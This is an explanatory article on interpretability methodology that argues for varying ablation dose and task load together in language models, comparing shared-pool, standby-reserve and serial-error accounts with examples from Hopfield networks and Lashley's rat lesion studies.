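# Varying ablation strength and task load together in language models

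## Why vary the damage and the difficulty of the task together?

Researchers often study how language models work by using ablation, which means removing or corrupting part of a model's internal activity during a run to see which abilities suffer. In most ablation experiments, they switch a part off and test the model on one task. In a few, they vary both the amount of damage and the difficulty of the task, and measure how well the model does at the combinations. They do this to find out whether the model needs the part at every level of difficulty or only when the task is hard.

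In a hypothetical experiment, a prompt lists people and the food each of them loves, then asks who loves pie. To find out what a set of attention heads does in this task, a researcher ablates them. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The researcher finds no reliable change in accuracy when the prompt names 2 people, but accuracy falls from 100% to 78% when it names 10.

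The heads may be a standby reserve that the model needs only on hard prompts, in which case a researcher could remove them completely without harm on easy ones. But they could equally be a shared pool that the task needs at every level of difficulty, and the intact model may have more of them than it needs. If so, the ablation removed part of the pool and left enough for 2 people but too little for 10, and removing the whole pool would ruin the 2-person prompt as well.

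Small errors that add up would also produce the result. Suppose the heads do a necessary job, and the damage gives each name an independent 2.5% chance of a mix-up. The model then handles 2 names without a mix-up 95% of the time (0.975²) and 10 names 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰). With 100 test prompts, 5 errors with the damage against none without it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the researcher would report no effect at 2 people, even though the heads do the same job there as at 10. Alternatively, the heads may have no particular connection with lists of people, and 10 names may be so close to the model's limit that any damage of that size would make it fail.

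### What a researcher removes

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and much later work has adopted their terms. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers, a vector they call the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs read from the residual stream and add their results back into it. The stream does no processing itself, so at any depth it is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

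Only attention heads move information from one position to another. For the current token, a head gives every earlier position a weight, takes the weighted average of what those positions contain, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. If the prompt reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", one or more heads must bring "Ann" to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer. The heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs, so a researcher can turn off one head and leave the others running.

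The crudest way to silence a head is to set its output to zero, but later layers may depend on some constant amount that the head always supplies. Many researchers therefore replace the output with its average over many prompts, which keeps the constant and removes what was specific to the current prompt. Others substitute the output from a different prompt or add random noise. The choice of replacement can determine the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a small set of components and replaced everything else. The model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it came from other inputs.

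The dose is the strength of an ablation. If a head's normal output is *h* and the replacement is *r*, the researcher can change the output to (1 − α)*h* + α*r*. Setting α = 0 leaves the output unchanged, and α = 1 replaces it completely. For noise, the dose is its size, σ. Some researchers instead remove whole heads or layers and count them, which gives a coarser measure of the damage.

### Three ways to make the task harder

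Load, written *k*, is how much a task demands. The pie prompt comes from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), which studies how models look up one member of a pair from the other. The prompt's load is its entity count. Each added clause, such as "Tim loves tea", gives the model another pair to keep apart from the rest, and the paper used lists of up to 20 such groups.

Hop count is the number of steps between the facts and the answer. For example, completing "Ruth is Omar's mother. Omar is Lena's father. Therefore Ruth is Lena's" with "grandmother" takes two hops. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) generated such family stories with 2 to 10 hops and required a single-token answer, so the model could not write down the intermediate relations. They wanted to know whether models use some of their layers only for harder problems.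 This is close to the question of standby reserves, but they did not vary the strength of any ablation.

To raise the context length, a researcher pads the prompt, for example by putting two pages about the weather between "Ann loves pie." and "Who loves pie?" The padding adds no new pair and no new step, only more text in which the model must find the relevant sentence.

These loads tend to rise together. A list of 10 people is also a longer text than a list of 2, so an experimenter who wants to attribute a failure to the number of people has to rule out the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate analysis to do this.

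### One cell, one column, one row

A dose-load grid is an experiment that measures performance at every combination of several doses and several loads. The table below continues the invented case, assuming the original ablation was a half dose. Entries are percentages of correct answers. A model that guesses among the names in the prompt would score 50, 20 and 10.

| Dose α | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people |
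|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 95 | 78 |
| 1, if the heads are a standby reserve | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 1, if the heads are a shared pool | 50 | 20 | 10 |

Testing one level of damage at one level of difficulty shows only how much harm that combination causes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a related criticism of research on compensation inside models, in which other components often seem to compensate when one is deleted. A deletion is only one point on a scale of damage, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on after the loss from one that responds in proportion to any disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues varied the amount of damage and found that 68 of the 81 downstream components they tested responded roughly linearly, with no threshold. Their task was judging whether a statement is true or false, and they did not vary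 how hard the judgement was.

A full dose curve at one load, which is one column of the table, can still be ambiguous. The column for 10 people is 100, 78, 10 whether the heads are a reserve or a pool. The column for 2 people would distinguish those two accounts, but if it stays flat, the heads may instead have nothing to do with the task.

A real dose curve has the same limits. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed increasing numbers of attention heads from a model with 1,920 of them and tested it on mathematics problems. Removing 128 heads made no detectable difference, removing 256 made a small one, and removing 512 lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%. This suggests that the model had spare capacity that ran out. But the paper used the same mix of problems at every dose, so the curve doesn't show whether the model could still have solved easier problems after losing 512 heads, or whether it would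 have failed on harder ones after losing 128. Removing 512 random heads lowered accuracy to 37%, so about three quarters of the loss came from the amount of damage and the rest from the choice of heads.

Measuring a load curve at one dose gives only one row of the dose-by-load table. At half dose, that row is 100, 95, 78 for both the reserve and the pool, so it can't distinguish them. The full-dose row is more informative, because a model that still scores 100 with 2 people after losing the heads entirely did not need them at that load. But this row can't rule out that the 10-person prompt is just fragile, and that equal damage elsewhere in the model would have produced the same scores.

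For this reason, a researcher needs the same measurements on a randomly chosen set of components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that removing any components reduces what a network can do, so they compare each targeted ablation with a random one of the same number and type of components. They also ablated the components important for one task and tested the model on another. When they ablated whole heads and MLPs, the damage was nearly the same as from ablating the tested task's own components, differing by 0.7 percentage points with one method of selecting components and 5.4 with another.

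The undamaged model's row matters as much. In the invented table its accuracy stays flat as the load rises, which seldom happens with real models. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested llama4-maverick on keeping track of labels whose values kept changing. With no ablation and texts of the same length, the model was right almost 100% of the time with 2 labels and less than 5% of the time with 46. Anyone who measured only a damaged model would have blamed the damage for that fall. Differences in starting accuracy can also distort a comparison between two tasks. The experiment planned in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) therefore counts a larger loss on one task as evidence only if the undamaged model does about equally well on both.

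The middle column helps test the account of accumulating errors. A 2.5% risk of error per name predicts 88% accuracy at 5 people, but the observed accuracy is 95%. With enough prompts, the gap at 2 people between the predicted 95% and the observed 100% would also be detectable.

### What easy prompts can hide

A component that seems unimportant on easy prompts may be needed for hard ones. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2, a small model, completes sentences about two people, such as Mary and John. It identified attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads that normally contribute little but take over when a researcher ablates the regular ones. So even when a sentence names only two people, a single ablation can make a component look less important than it is.

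Tasks with more people may involve parts of the model that a two-person study would never find. Earlier work on two or three pairs had concluded that models look up a name by its place in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that with 20 groups, this method governs the answer only near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounts for about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relies more on other methods, such as finding the name through the food that goes with it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found a similar problem with circuits, which are small sets of connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. In one model, a circuit found using questions about the first item in a list recovered 0.93 of the full model's performance on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Only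 43 of 136 pairs of task variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant. Some of the variants differ only in grammar or subject matter, not in load, but others differ in whether the sentences have two people or three.

Engineers act on judgements of this kind when they delete layers to make a model cheaper to run. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from the model Qwen3-8B. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, declined gradually. Its score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning, collapsed after one layer was removed and was near zero once a tenth were gone. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that removing one layer at a time hurt mathematics and programming far more than summarization. These results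 are good reasons to distrust an easy test, but they are weak evidence about task load, because a knowledge quiz and a mathematics competition differ in much more than the number of steps.

*ZenBrain* (2026) changes the load more cleanly, though it studies a memory system that runs alongside a language model rather than the model's own layers. Its developers removed 15 components one at a time. When stored memories decayed at 0.15 per day, only 1 of the 15 removals counted as harmful. At 0.25 per day, 10 of the same removals did, and five went from having no effect to causing a loss of more than 89%. The developers expect other systems with redundant parts to behave this way, but they have not tested any.

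Experiments on language models rarely test many levels of both damage and task load, and much of the evidence comes from partial grids. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reviews four well-known intervention studies and notes that none of them varies the demand of the task while holding the text fixed. Some studies vary only the damage, such as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), which scaled a set of heads from zero to three times normal strength in eight models. Others vary only the load, such as *Unable to Forget* (2025), which changed the number of items an intact model had to track and how often each one was updated.

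Two recent studies come closer to varying both together. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tests three strengths of ablation on each of fourteen tasks. The strongest ablation left simple classification almost unchanged but brought accuracy close to zero on a separate set of two-hop questions. However, the fourteen tasks differ in kind, so they don't form a single scale of difficulty. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, uses a task with such a scale, in which the model reads a stream of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter *N* places back. Gong replaced the output of the ten most important heads with its average at *N* = 2, 3 and 4, in 15 models. The models became worse at telling matches from non-matches in 42 of 43 combinations of model and load, while doing the same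 to ten random heads had no effect in the median case. These results show that the heads matter at each of the three loads, but because Gong tested only one strength of head ablation, they don't show how much of the heads' output could be removed before performance fell.

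## What pattern would a reserve leave, and what pattern a necessary computation?

A dose-load grid can settle the question only if the competing explanations predict different grids. Four simple models cover the main explanations: a necessary computation with no slack, a shared pool, a standby reserve, and a chain of steps that each carry a small risk of error. Each model has a short equation that follows from its definition by simple algebra. These equations are not published results, and a real language model may not fit any of them.

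To keep the equations short, we assume that guesses are never right, so chance accuracy is zero. (If guesses succeed a fraction *g* of the time, an accuracy of *A* becomes *g* + (1 − *g*)*A*.) The most useful quantity to compare is the critical dose, the dose at which performance has fallen halfway from its undamaged level to chance. A model that starts near 100% gets about half the answers right at this dose.

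### A necessary computation with no slack

In the prompt that lists people and the foods they love, some heads must bring the word "pie" from the question to the position where the model produces its answer. There is one such word whether the list has 2 people or 10, so this job doesn't grow with the list. If the heads that do it have nothing to spare, a small loss spoils the answer, and it does so as readily for 2 people as for 10. In symbols,

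accuracy = A₀(k) × f(α)

where A₀(k) is the undamaged model's accuracy at load *k*, and f(α) falls from 1 to 0 as the dose rises. Since f does not depend on *k*, it reaches one half at the same dose for every load.

A convenient choice for f is Φ((0.15 − α)/0.05), where Φ is the normal cumulative curve, an S-shaped function that equals 0.16 at −1, 0.5 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. If the undamaged model is always right, accuracy for any list length is 84% at a dose of 0.1, 50% at 0.15 and practically zero at 0.3.

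The undamaged model may do worse on long lists for reasons unrelated to these heads. Suppose it scores 100% with 2 people and 60% with 8, and a dose of 0.15 halves both scores. The score then falls by 50 percentage points on the easy prompt and 30 on the hard one. Anyone who compared these drops would conclude that the heads matter more on easy prompts, although the critical dose is 0.15 in both cases.

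### A shared pool

In a shared pool, the load draws on the part that the researcher damages. Suppose a set of heads can keep *C* items apart, each item takes up one unit of that capacity, and a dose of α removes a fraction α of it. The damaged heads can then handle C(1 − α) items. If every prompt were equally demanding, accuracy would drop from 100% to zero as soon as *k* exceeded that number. Some lists are easier to confuse than others, so a spread *s* blurs the drop into a slope:

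accuracy = Φ((C(1 − α) − k)/s)

Accuracy is 50% when the remaining capacity equals the demand, C(1 − α) = k. This happens at a critical dose of 1 − k/C, which falls linearly as the load rises. The formula is slightly off when *k* is close to *C*, because the undamaged model then makes errors too. With C = 10 and s = 1, the critical dose is 0.8 at 2 items, 0.5 at 5 items and 0.2 at 8 items. At a dose of 0.3, the heads have room for 7 items. Five items leave 2 units to spare, so accuracy is Φ(2), or about 98%. Eight items are 1 too many, so accuracy is Φ(−1), or about 16%.

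A researcher who tested only hard prompts could easily mistake this pool for a computation with no slack, because both models predict 84% with 8 items and a dose of 0.1. With 5 items and the same dose, the pool model predicts almost 100%, while the other still predicts 84%.

The equation also makes damage and difficulty interchangeable. With C = 10, removing a tenth of the pool has the same effect as adding one item to the list. So 5 items at a dose of 0.3 give the same 98% as 8 items with no damage. Stern (2002), in *What is cognitive reserve?*, draws a rough parallel for the human brain, where damage in effect makes a task harder.

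Neurologists have long used a version of the pool to explain why similar brain damage disables one person and spares another. Stern cites ten elderly people who had been mentally normal but whose brains, at death, showed advanced Alzheimer's disease. The researchers who described them suggested that these people's brains were larger than average. In the threshold model that Paul Satz reviewed in 1993, each person has a certain brain reserve capacity, a hypothetical quantity that might correspond to brain size or the number of synapses. Symptoms appear when damage reduces this reserve below a critical level. Someone with earlier, unnoticed damage has less reserve left and can tolerate only a smaller new lesion.

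In terms of the pool equation, this account lets *C* differ between people and holds the task constant, so it predicts how much damage each person can take but not how that amount changes with task difficulty. Stern contrasts it with cognitive reserve, in which two people have the same number of synapses and one uses them more efficiently. For example, a person who uses half a unit on each item would have a critical dose of 0.6 at 8 items instead of 0.2, but doubling the capacity to 20 would have the same effect. The critical dose depends only on the ratio of demand to capacity, so we can't tell from it whether a model has a larger pool or uses its pool more efficiently.

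In 1975 the psychologists Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow described a more general curve for limited resources, which Smith (2003) summarises in *Course Handout*. The curve plots performance against the resources available to a mental process. Below a minimum, the process does nothing. Performance then jumps to a base level and rises with resources until it reaches a plateau, where more resources don't help because the information itself is the limit. For instance, a reader can't make out a badly blurred word by trying harder. Norman and Bobrow called performance on the plateau data-limited and performance below it resource-limited.

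Ablation moves a model leftward along such a curve. If an easy task reaches its plateau with few resources, a large dose may leave the model on the plateau and appear harmless. Unlike the smooth function Φ, Norman and Bobrow's idealised curve also has a flat stretch partway up, where a process needs a further minimum amount of resources before it improves again. So even if two neighbouring doses on a real dose curve give equal accuracy, the next dose may still be harmful.

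The pool equation assumes that the load and the ablation affect the same resource, which may be false. According to *Interpretations of Task Difficulty in terms of Resources*, researchers had taken interference between two simultaneous tasks as a sign that both draw on one capacity. *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* proposed a model with several capacities. Suppose that a longer list draws on one capacity and the ablated heads supply another, of which the task always uses 4 units out of 10. The critical dose is then 0.6 at every load. A constant critical dose therefore shows that this kind of load does not draw on the ablated part, but it takes a low critical dose to show that the part has no slack.

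### A standby reserve

Suppose instead that the rest of the model can handle *B* items without the ablated part, and the part adds room for *R* more:

accuracy = Φ((B + R(1 − α) − k)/s)

With B = 7, R = 3 and s = 1, the undamaged model again has a total capacity of 10. Complete removal leaves room for 7 items. Accuracy then stays at 100% with 2 items and 98% with 5, but falls to 16% with 8. No dose brings the model halfway to chance with 2 or 5 items, so those lists have no critical dose. For 8 items, the critical dose is about two thirds.

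Removing this reserve completely gives exactly the same accuracies as ablating the shared pool at a dose of 0.3, because the reserve supplies 3 of the 10 units, and removing it is the same as removing 30% of a pool. A researcher who finds only some of the heads in a pool and ablates those completely will therefore see the pattern of a standby reserve. So if removing heads completely does no harm at low load, that doesn't show that they are idle on easy prompts, or that they do anything different from the heads that remain.

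A researcher has to look at a part's activity in the undamaged model to find out whether it is idle until the load rises. In brain imaging studies, healthy people often use the same areas more strongly or bring in additional ones when a task gets harder. Stern uses the term "cognitive reserve" only for this normal response to demand, and "compensation" for a damaged brain's use of areas that an undamaged one would not use.

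A reserve and a necessary computation are hard to tell apart. Stern describes a study in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls learned lists of one, three or eight words. On the longest list, the patients had more activity than the controls in some regions. The researchers first took this for a response specific to the disease, but later found with a different analysis that both groups used the same network. The patients probably used it differently because the task was harder for them. The same problem can arise in an experiment on a language model when a component becomes more active after an ablation. The component may be a backup that responds to the damage, or a part the intact model would also use on a harder prompt.

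### Errors that multiply

In the serial-error model, a task consists of *k* steps, and each succeeds independently with the same probability *q*. The model answers correctly only if every step succeeds, and damage lowers *q*:

accuracy = q(α)^k

Suppose an ablation lowers *q* from 0.99 to 0.95. Accuracy then falls from 98% to 90% on a task with 2 steps, and from 92% to 66% on a task with 8. The loss is 8 percentage points on the easy task and 26 on the hard one, even though the model has no reserve and the ablation harms every step equally.

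The critical dose also falls with load. Accuracy is half its undamaged level when q(α)/q(0) = 2^(−1/k), which is 0.71 for 2 steps and 0.92 for 8. Accuracy therefore halves after a 29% loss of reliability per step on a 2-step task, but after only an 8% loss on an 8-step task. Finding that the critical dose falls as tasks get harder is not enough to show that the model uses a shared pool.

The logarithm of accuracy separates these two explanations. Taking logarithms of the equation and dividing by *k* gives

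−ln(accuracy)/k = −ln q(α)

The right-hand side does not contain *k*, so at a fixed dose the left-hand side should be the same at every load. When errors are rare, it is close to the error rate per step. For q = 0.95, it is 0.051 whether the task has 2 steps or 8. In the shared pool at a dose of 0.3, it rises from almost zero at 2 items to 0.005 at 5 and 0.23 at 8. In the computation with no slack at a dose of 0.1, it falls from 0.086 at 2 items to 0.022 at 8, because the same single risk of failure is divided by more items.

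If the undamaged model already makes errors, the researcher should divide the damaged accuracy by the undamaged accuracy at the same load before computing the measure. The serial-error model assumes that adding a step doesn't make the other steps harder. If each extra name makes every lookup a little more confusing, the error rate per step rises with load even though no pool has run out. A steep rise over a short range of loads, like the fiftyfold one above, is therefore better evidence for a pool than a gradual one.

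### Which measurements separate the models

The table gives the percentage of correct answers each model predicts at loads of 2, 5 and 8, in that order. The predictions are based on the numbers above and on assumed values of *q* in the serial-error model: 0.99 without damage, 0.95 at a dose of 0.3 and zero after complete removal.

| Model | No damage | Dose 0.3 | Complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|
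| Necessary computation, no slack | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shared pool | 100, 100, 98 | 100, 98, 16 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Standby reserve | 100, 100, 98 | 100, 100, 86 | 100, 98, 16 |
| Serial errors | 98, 95, 92 | 90, 77, 66 | 0, 0, 0 |

To tell a standby reserve from a shared pool, a researcher can remove the part completely and test the model at the lowest load. Accuracy should then be 100% if the part is a reserve and 2% if it is a shared pool. High accuracy could also mean that the ablation missed some of the pool, so the researcher still has to check, for example by ablating more heads of the same kind until easy prompts fail or no candidates remain.

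Partial ablation at several loads can distinguish a shared pool from a necessary computation with no slack, whereas complete removal makes both fail at every load. At a dose of 0.3, the pool handles short lists but fails on long ones, while the computation with no slack fails on all of them. Researchers have to try several doses because they don't know in advance which will reveal the difference. At a dose of 0.02, both models would have scored close to 100% at all three loads.

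Ablating the ten heads in Gong's letter-memory experiment harmed performance even at the lowest load tested. By this reasoning, the heads are not a standby reserve that the models can do without at that load. They could still belong to a shared pool or perform a computation with no spare capacity.

A pool and serial errors produce differently shaped declines in score from easy to hard prompts. Two loads are too few to show the difference, because at a dose of 0.3 a pool with a wider spread could reproduce the serial-error scores at 2 and 8 steps. A middle load constrains the shape, and each additional load constrains it further. How well a given number of prompts can separate the two curves has to be estimated, and whether an effect counts as larger on hard tasks can depend on the scale of measurement.

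Psychologists had a similar dispute about resources. Some of their tests for a limited resource relied on an interaction, in which the effect of reducing the resource depends on the difficulty of the task. *Resources-a theoretical soup stone?* (1984) argues that many such effects are equally likely if no limited resource exists, and that three tests built on the interaction are valid only under severe constraints. The serial-error model is a simple case of this problem, because it produces a strong interaction between dose and load through multiplication alone.

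### A memory whose limits are known exactly

Physicists have calculated how noise and load together limit the Hopfield network, a simple memory. It has *N* connected units, each either on or off, and it stores patterns of on and off units in the strengths of the connections. When the network starts from a corrupted version of a stored pattern, the units push one another back toward the original.

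The load is the number of stored patterns per unit, p/N. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, calculated that at low noise the network works as a memory up to a load of about 0.14, or 140 patterns in a network of 1,000 units. (They write α for the load, but here α means the dose.) Below the critical load and with no noise, the network recovers patterns with less than 1.5% error, according to *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation*.

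Noise in such a network goes by the name of temperature, *T*. At T = 0 each unit always obeys the input from its neighbours, and at higher temperatures it disobeys more often. For a network that stores only a few patterns, a short calculation gives the effect. Let *m* be the overlap with the correct pattern, which is 1 if every unit is right and 0 if only half are, as in a random guess. The correct pattern then gives each unit an input of strength *m*, and noise reduces the average response to tanh(m/T). The network can hold the pattern only if this response sustains the overlap that caused it, so

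m = tanh(m/T)

At T = 0.5 the solution is m = 0.96, which means 98% of the units are right. At T = 0.9 the solution is m = 0.53, and 76% of the units are right. At T = 1 and above the only solution is m = 0, and the network cannot retain even one pattern.

The greatest possible load therefore falls from about 0.14 patterns per unit without noise to zero at T = 1. This happens because stored patterns interfere with one another. The wanted pattern gives a unit an input of strength 1, and the others add random contributions with a typical size of √(p/N). At a load of 0.14 this size is 0.37, so the unit can tolerate less noise from any other source.

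The network behaves like a shared pool, one of the four models. A lightly loaded network keeps its memories under noise that would wipe out those of a heavily loaded one, but enough noise destroys memory at every load. No units are held in reserve, because every unit takes part in every pattern. The comparison with ablation is loose, since temperature disturbs all the units equally, while an ablation usually targets a few components.

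### Lashley's rats

The American psychologist Karl Lashley varied brain damage and task difficulty together in experiments reported in his 1929 book *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*. He removed parts of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, from rats and counted their errors as they learned mazes. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes the book's best-known graph, which shows errors in mazes of three levels of difficulty after six degrees of damage. Larger lesions caused more errors in every maze, and the effect was much greater in the difficult ones.

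Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, concluded that how fast rats learn some habits depends on how much cortex they have lost, not on where they lost it. This is close to the idea of a shared pool. Lashley called the dependence on quantity "mass action" and the ability of one area to stand in for another "equipotentiality".

A larger experiment did not confirm the evidence that difficulty made the effect of lesions worse. The 1929 mazes had 1, 3 and 8 blind alleys. The longest was 6.5 times as difficult as the shortest for normal rats and 20.6 times for rats with lesions. But the mazes also differed in their general plan, so the number of alleys might not have been the cause. In the follow-up, *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley used a single maze with a regular left-right plan and closed off parts of it to leave 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys.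 They trained 127 rats with lesions and 60 without, using a separate group for each length.

The table shows each group's average number of training errors, excluding the first trial. Lashley and Wiley had too few rats with lesions of 40% or more to calculate reliable averages.

| Cortex removed | 4 alleys | 8 alleys | 12 alleys | 16 alleys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 67 | 86 | 121 |
| Under 10% | 33 | 90 | 115 | 203 |
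| 10–19% | 112 | 201 | 449 | 1,155 |
| 20–29% | 260 | 362 | 706 | 1,119 |
| 30–39% | 361 | 1,119 | 3,460 | 1,467 |

Normal rats made 5.5 times as many errors in the longest maze as in the shortest, and rats with lesions made 5.6 times as many. Lashley and Wiley concluded that when difficulty comes from repeating similar elements, damage leaves the relative difficulty of the tasks unchanged. They compared errors as ratios, but the absolute increase in errors was larger in the longest maze. Rats with 30–39% of the cortex gone made 339 more errors than normal rats in the shortest maze and about 1,350 more in the longest. As ratios, the increases were 16-fold and 12-fold.

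Averaged over all lesion sizes, damage multiplied errors by 11 to 14 in each of the four mazes. The serial-error model predicts a similar result, because damage in it raises the error rate at each step by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of steps. The match is only suggestive, since Lashley and Wiley counted errors over weeks of learning rather than measuring the chance of a perfect run.

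They also looked for a threshold, meaning an amount of damage the rats could sustain without harm. They found none. Lashley and Wiley also trained nearly all the rats in another maze with 8 blind alleys, and fitted this curve to the errors:

errors = 38.39 × e^(0.0698L)

where *L* is the percentage of cortex removed. On this curve errors double with every additional 10% of the cortex, starting from the smallest lesions. A pool with plenty of slack would have produced a flat stretch first. Still, an average over many animals can hide thresholds. If each rat had a threshold of its own, as in Satz's account of human patients, the average would rise smoothly even though every individual curve had a sharp bend. Some rats with large lesions did learn far better than others with equal damage, and Lashley and Wiley could not explain why.

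The follow-up also does not rule out an interaction among the worst-damaged animals. The 1929 experiment included more rats with very large lesions, and Lashley and Wiley thought that rats missing more than half the cortex accounted for much of the poor performance in its hardest maze. In the new experiment, they had to discard rats that never reached the food. Rats failed most often when they had large lesions and the maze was long, which is where an interaction would have appeared. To correct for this, Lashley and Wiley left out all rats with lesions above 40%. The ratio between the longest and shortest maze then rose from 5.6 to 6.2 for the damaged rats, compared with 5.5 for normal rats, but they considered this difference too small to matter.

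Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, later criticised how damage was measured, using Lashley's 1929 data on rats that had learned a maze before surgery and were retested on it afterwards. Lashley had reported that serious losses were rare when less than 15% of the cortex was gone. Thomas found significantly more errors in rats that had lost only 9.7–11.0%, all from an area toward the back of the brain. Among rats with lesions of 11.6–14.9%, five with damage to that area got worse, while four with little or no damage there showed no significant change.

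Four rats are too few to prove that their lesions were harmless. Rats with lesions of less than 5% in the same area also showed no loss, so the amount of damage must matter to some degree. But if location also matters, two rats that each lost 12% of the cortex may not have received the same dose. The same problem arises when a researcher measures damage to a language model by counting the attention heads removed.

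## How are damage and load given in measured amounts?

Researchers can vary the damage by ablating more or fewer heads, weakening a component by different amounts, removing particular directions from the model's activations, making its attention more uniform or adding noise. Each method has its own scale, and the same number on two scales rarely means the same amount of damage.

### Turning a component down

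The simplest graded ablation multiplies a component's output by a number between 0 and 1. A layer's attention output is the sum of what its heads write, and *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each head a gate, ξ:

attention output = ξ₁h₁ + ξ₂h₂ + … + ξₙhₙ

Here h₁ is what the first head would add to the residual stream, and so on. The paper used only ξ = 1, which leaves a head alone, and ξ = 0, which removes it. Values in between give a dose of α = 1 − ξ, at which the head writes (1 − α)h. Some papers, such as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, run the scale the other way, so that α = 0 means removal and α = 1 no change. In four of that paper's eight models, the effect that the heads support rose steadily along this scale, from 12–23% below normal at zero to 5–11% above it at two to three times normal strength. But in both versions of Llama, tripling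 the heads' output substantially reduced the effect, so how a model responds to weakening a head does not predict how it responds to strengthening it.

Other parts of the model can offset some of the dose's effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) weakened GPT-2's name-copying heads at doses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At the full dose, the model's preference for the right name fell from 2.58 to 2.36, a loss of only 9%. The first quarter of the dose lowered it by 0.081 and the last quarter by 0.041. As the dose increased, the backup heads' output rose to 115% of normal, while the output of random heads stayed within 1% of normal. α therefore measures how much the researcher removed, which can differ from how much the model lost after its backup heads responded. The paper tested one kind of sentence and did not vary the load.

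Scaling *h* is the same as blending it with a replacement *r* that is zero. Blending moves the output by α‖h − r‖, where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. Suppose a head's output has length 10 and is the sum of a constant part of length 8 and a prompt-specific part of length 6, at right angles to each other. Replacing the output completely (α = 1) with zero moves it by 10, while replacing it completely with its average, which is the constant part, moves it by 6. Both ablations remove everything specific to the prompt, but zeroing also removes the constant part.

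### Removing more of the model

A researcher who removes *m* of a model's *H* heads can measure the damage as the fraction m/H. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used seven such fractions from 1% to 20%, and replaced the heads' outputs with averages. Some of its models run the same layers several times. For these, the fraction counts each use of a head separately, so removing 10% of the uses differs from removing 10% of the heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used finer steps. It tested every number of zeroed heads from none to half of the total, with five random selections of the same size for comparison.

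Both papers ranked the heads and removed the top ones first. Successive removals do unequal damage because the first heads removed usually matter most. The ranking can also be biased toward one load. If a researcher ranks heads by their importance on easy prompts, the heads needed only for hard prompts come late in the order, and removing only a few heads will leave them in place.

A finer method removes directions instead of heads. If v₁ to vₘ are directions at right angles to one another, each of length 1, the ablation changes an internal state *x* to

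x′ = x − α[(x·v₁)v₁ + … + (x·vₘ)vₘ]

where x·v₁ is the amount of *x* that lies along v₁. This gives two doses, the number of directions *m* and the fraction α removed from each. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) makes a similar edit to a model's weights rather than its activity, and never merges the two doses into one. The choice of directions mattered a great deal. One such edit lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 79.1% to 55.6%, while a matched random edit left it at 77.8%.

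The amount removed from each direction and the number of directions ablated are best kept separate. Halving two directions and deleting one both remove one direction's worth of signal, but halving leaves a weak signal in both directions that later layers might amplify, while deletion leaves nothing of the deleted direction to recover.

Later layers can also write a deleted direction back into the residual stream. A researcher can prevent this by repeating the deletion across a band of consecutive layers. The width of the band is then the dose, as in Anthropic's workspace experiments. Damage may not increase evenly with width, because including a layer that never writes the direction adds no damage.

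### Flattening attention and adding noise

A head computes its attention weights from a score, sⱼ, for each earlier position *j*. Dividing the scores by a temperature *T* changes how sharply the head focuses:

weight on position j = exp(sⱼ/T) / Σ exp(sᵢ/T)

The sum runs over all the positions that the head can read. T = 1 is normal, and a higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the limit of very high temperature, where a head that can read *n* positions gives each a weight of 1/n. It varies the damage by flattening 4, 6 or all 8 heads in a layer. A flattened head still writes an average of the whole text so far, regardless of which words are relevant.

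Noise can be either relative or absolute. Relative noise has a length that is a fixed multiple, σ, of the activation's own length:

x′ = x + σ‖x‖u

where *u* is a random direction of length 1. Absolute noise adds a random number with standard deviation *s* to each of the vector's *d* entries. Its total length is about s√d, so it corresponds to a relative dose of s√d/‖x‖. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added noise with s = 100 to vectors with 768 entries and an average length of 24.42 in GPT-2. The noise was therefore about 113 times as long as the vector it disturbed. In a small Llama model with 2,048 entries and an average length of 44.08, the ratio was about 103.

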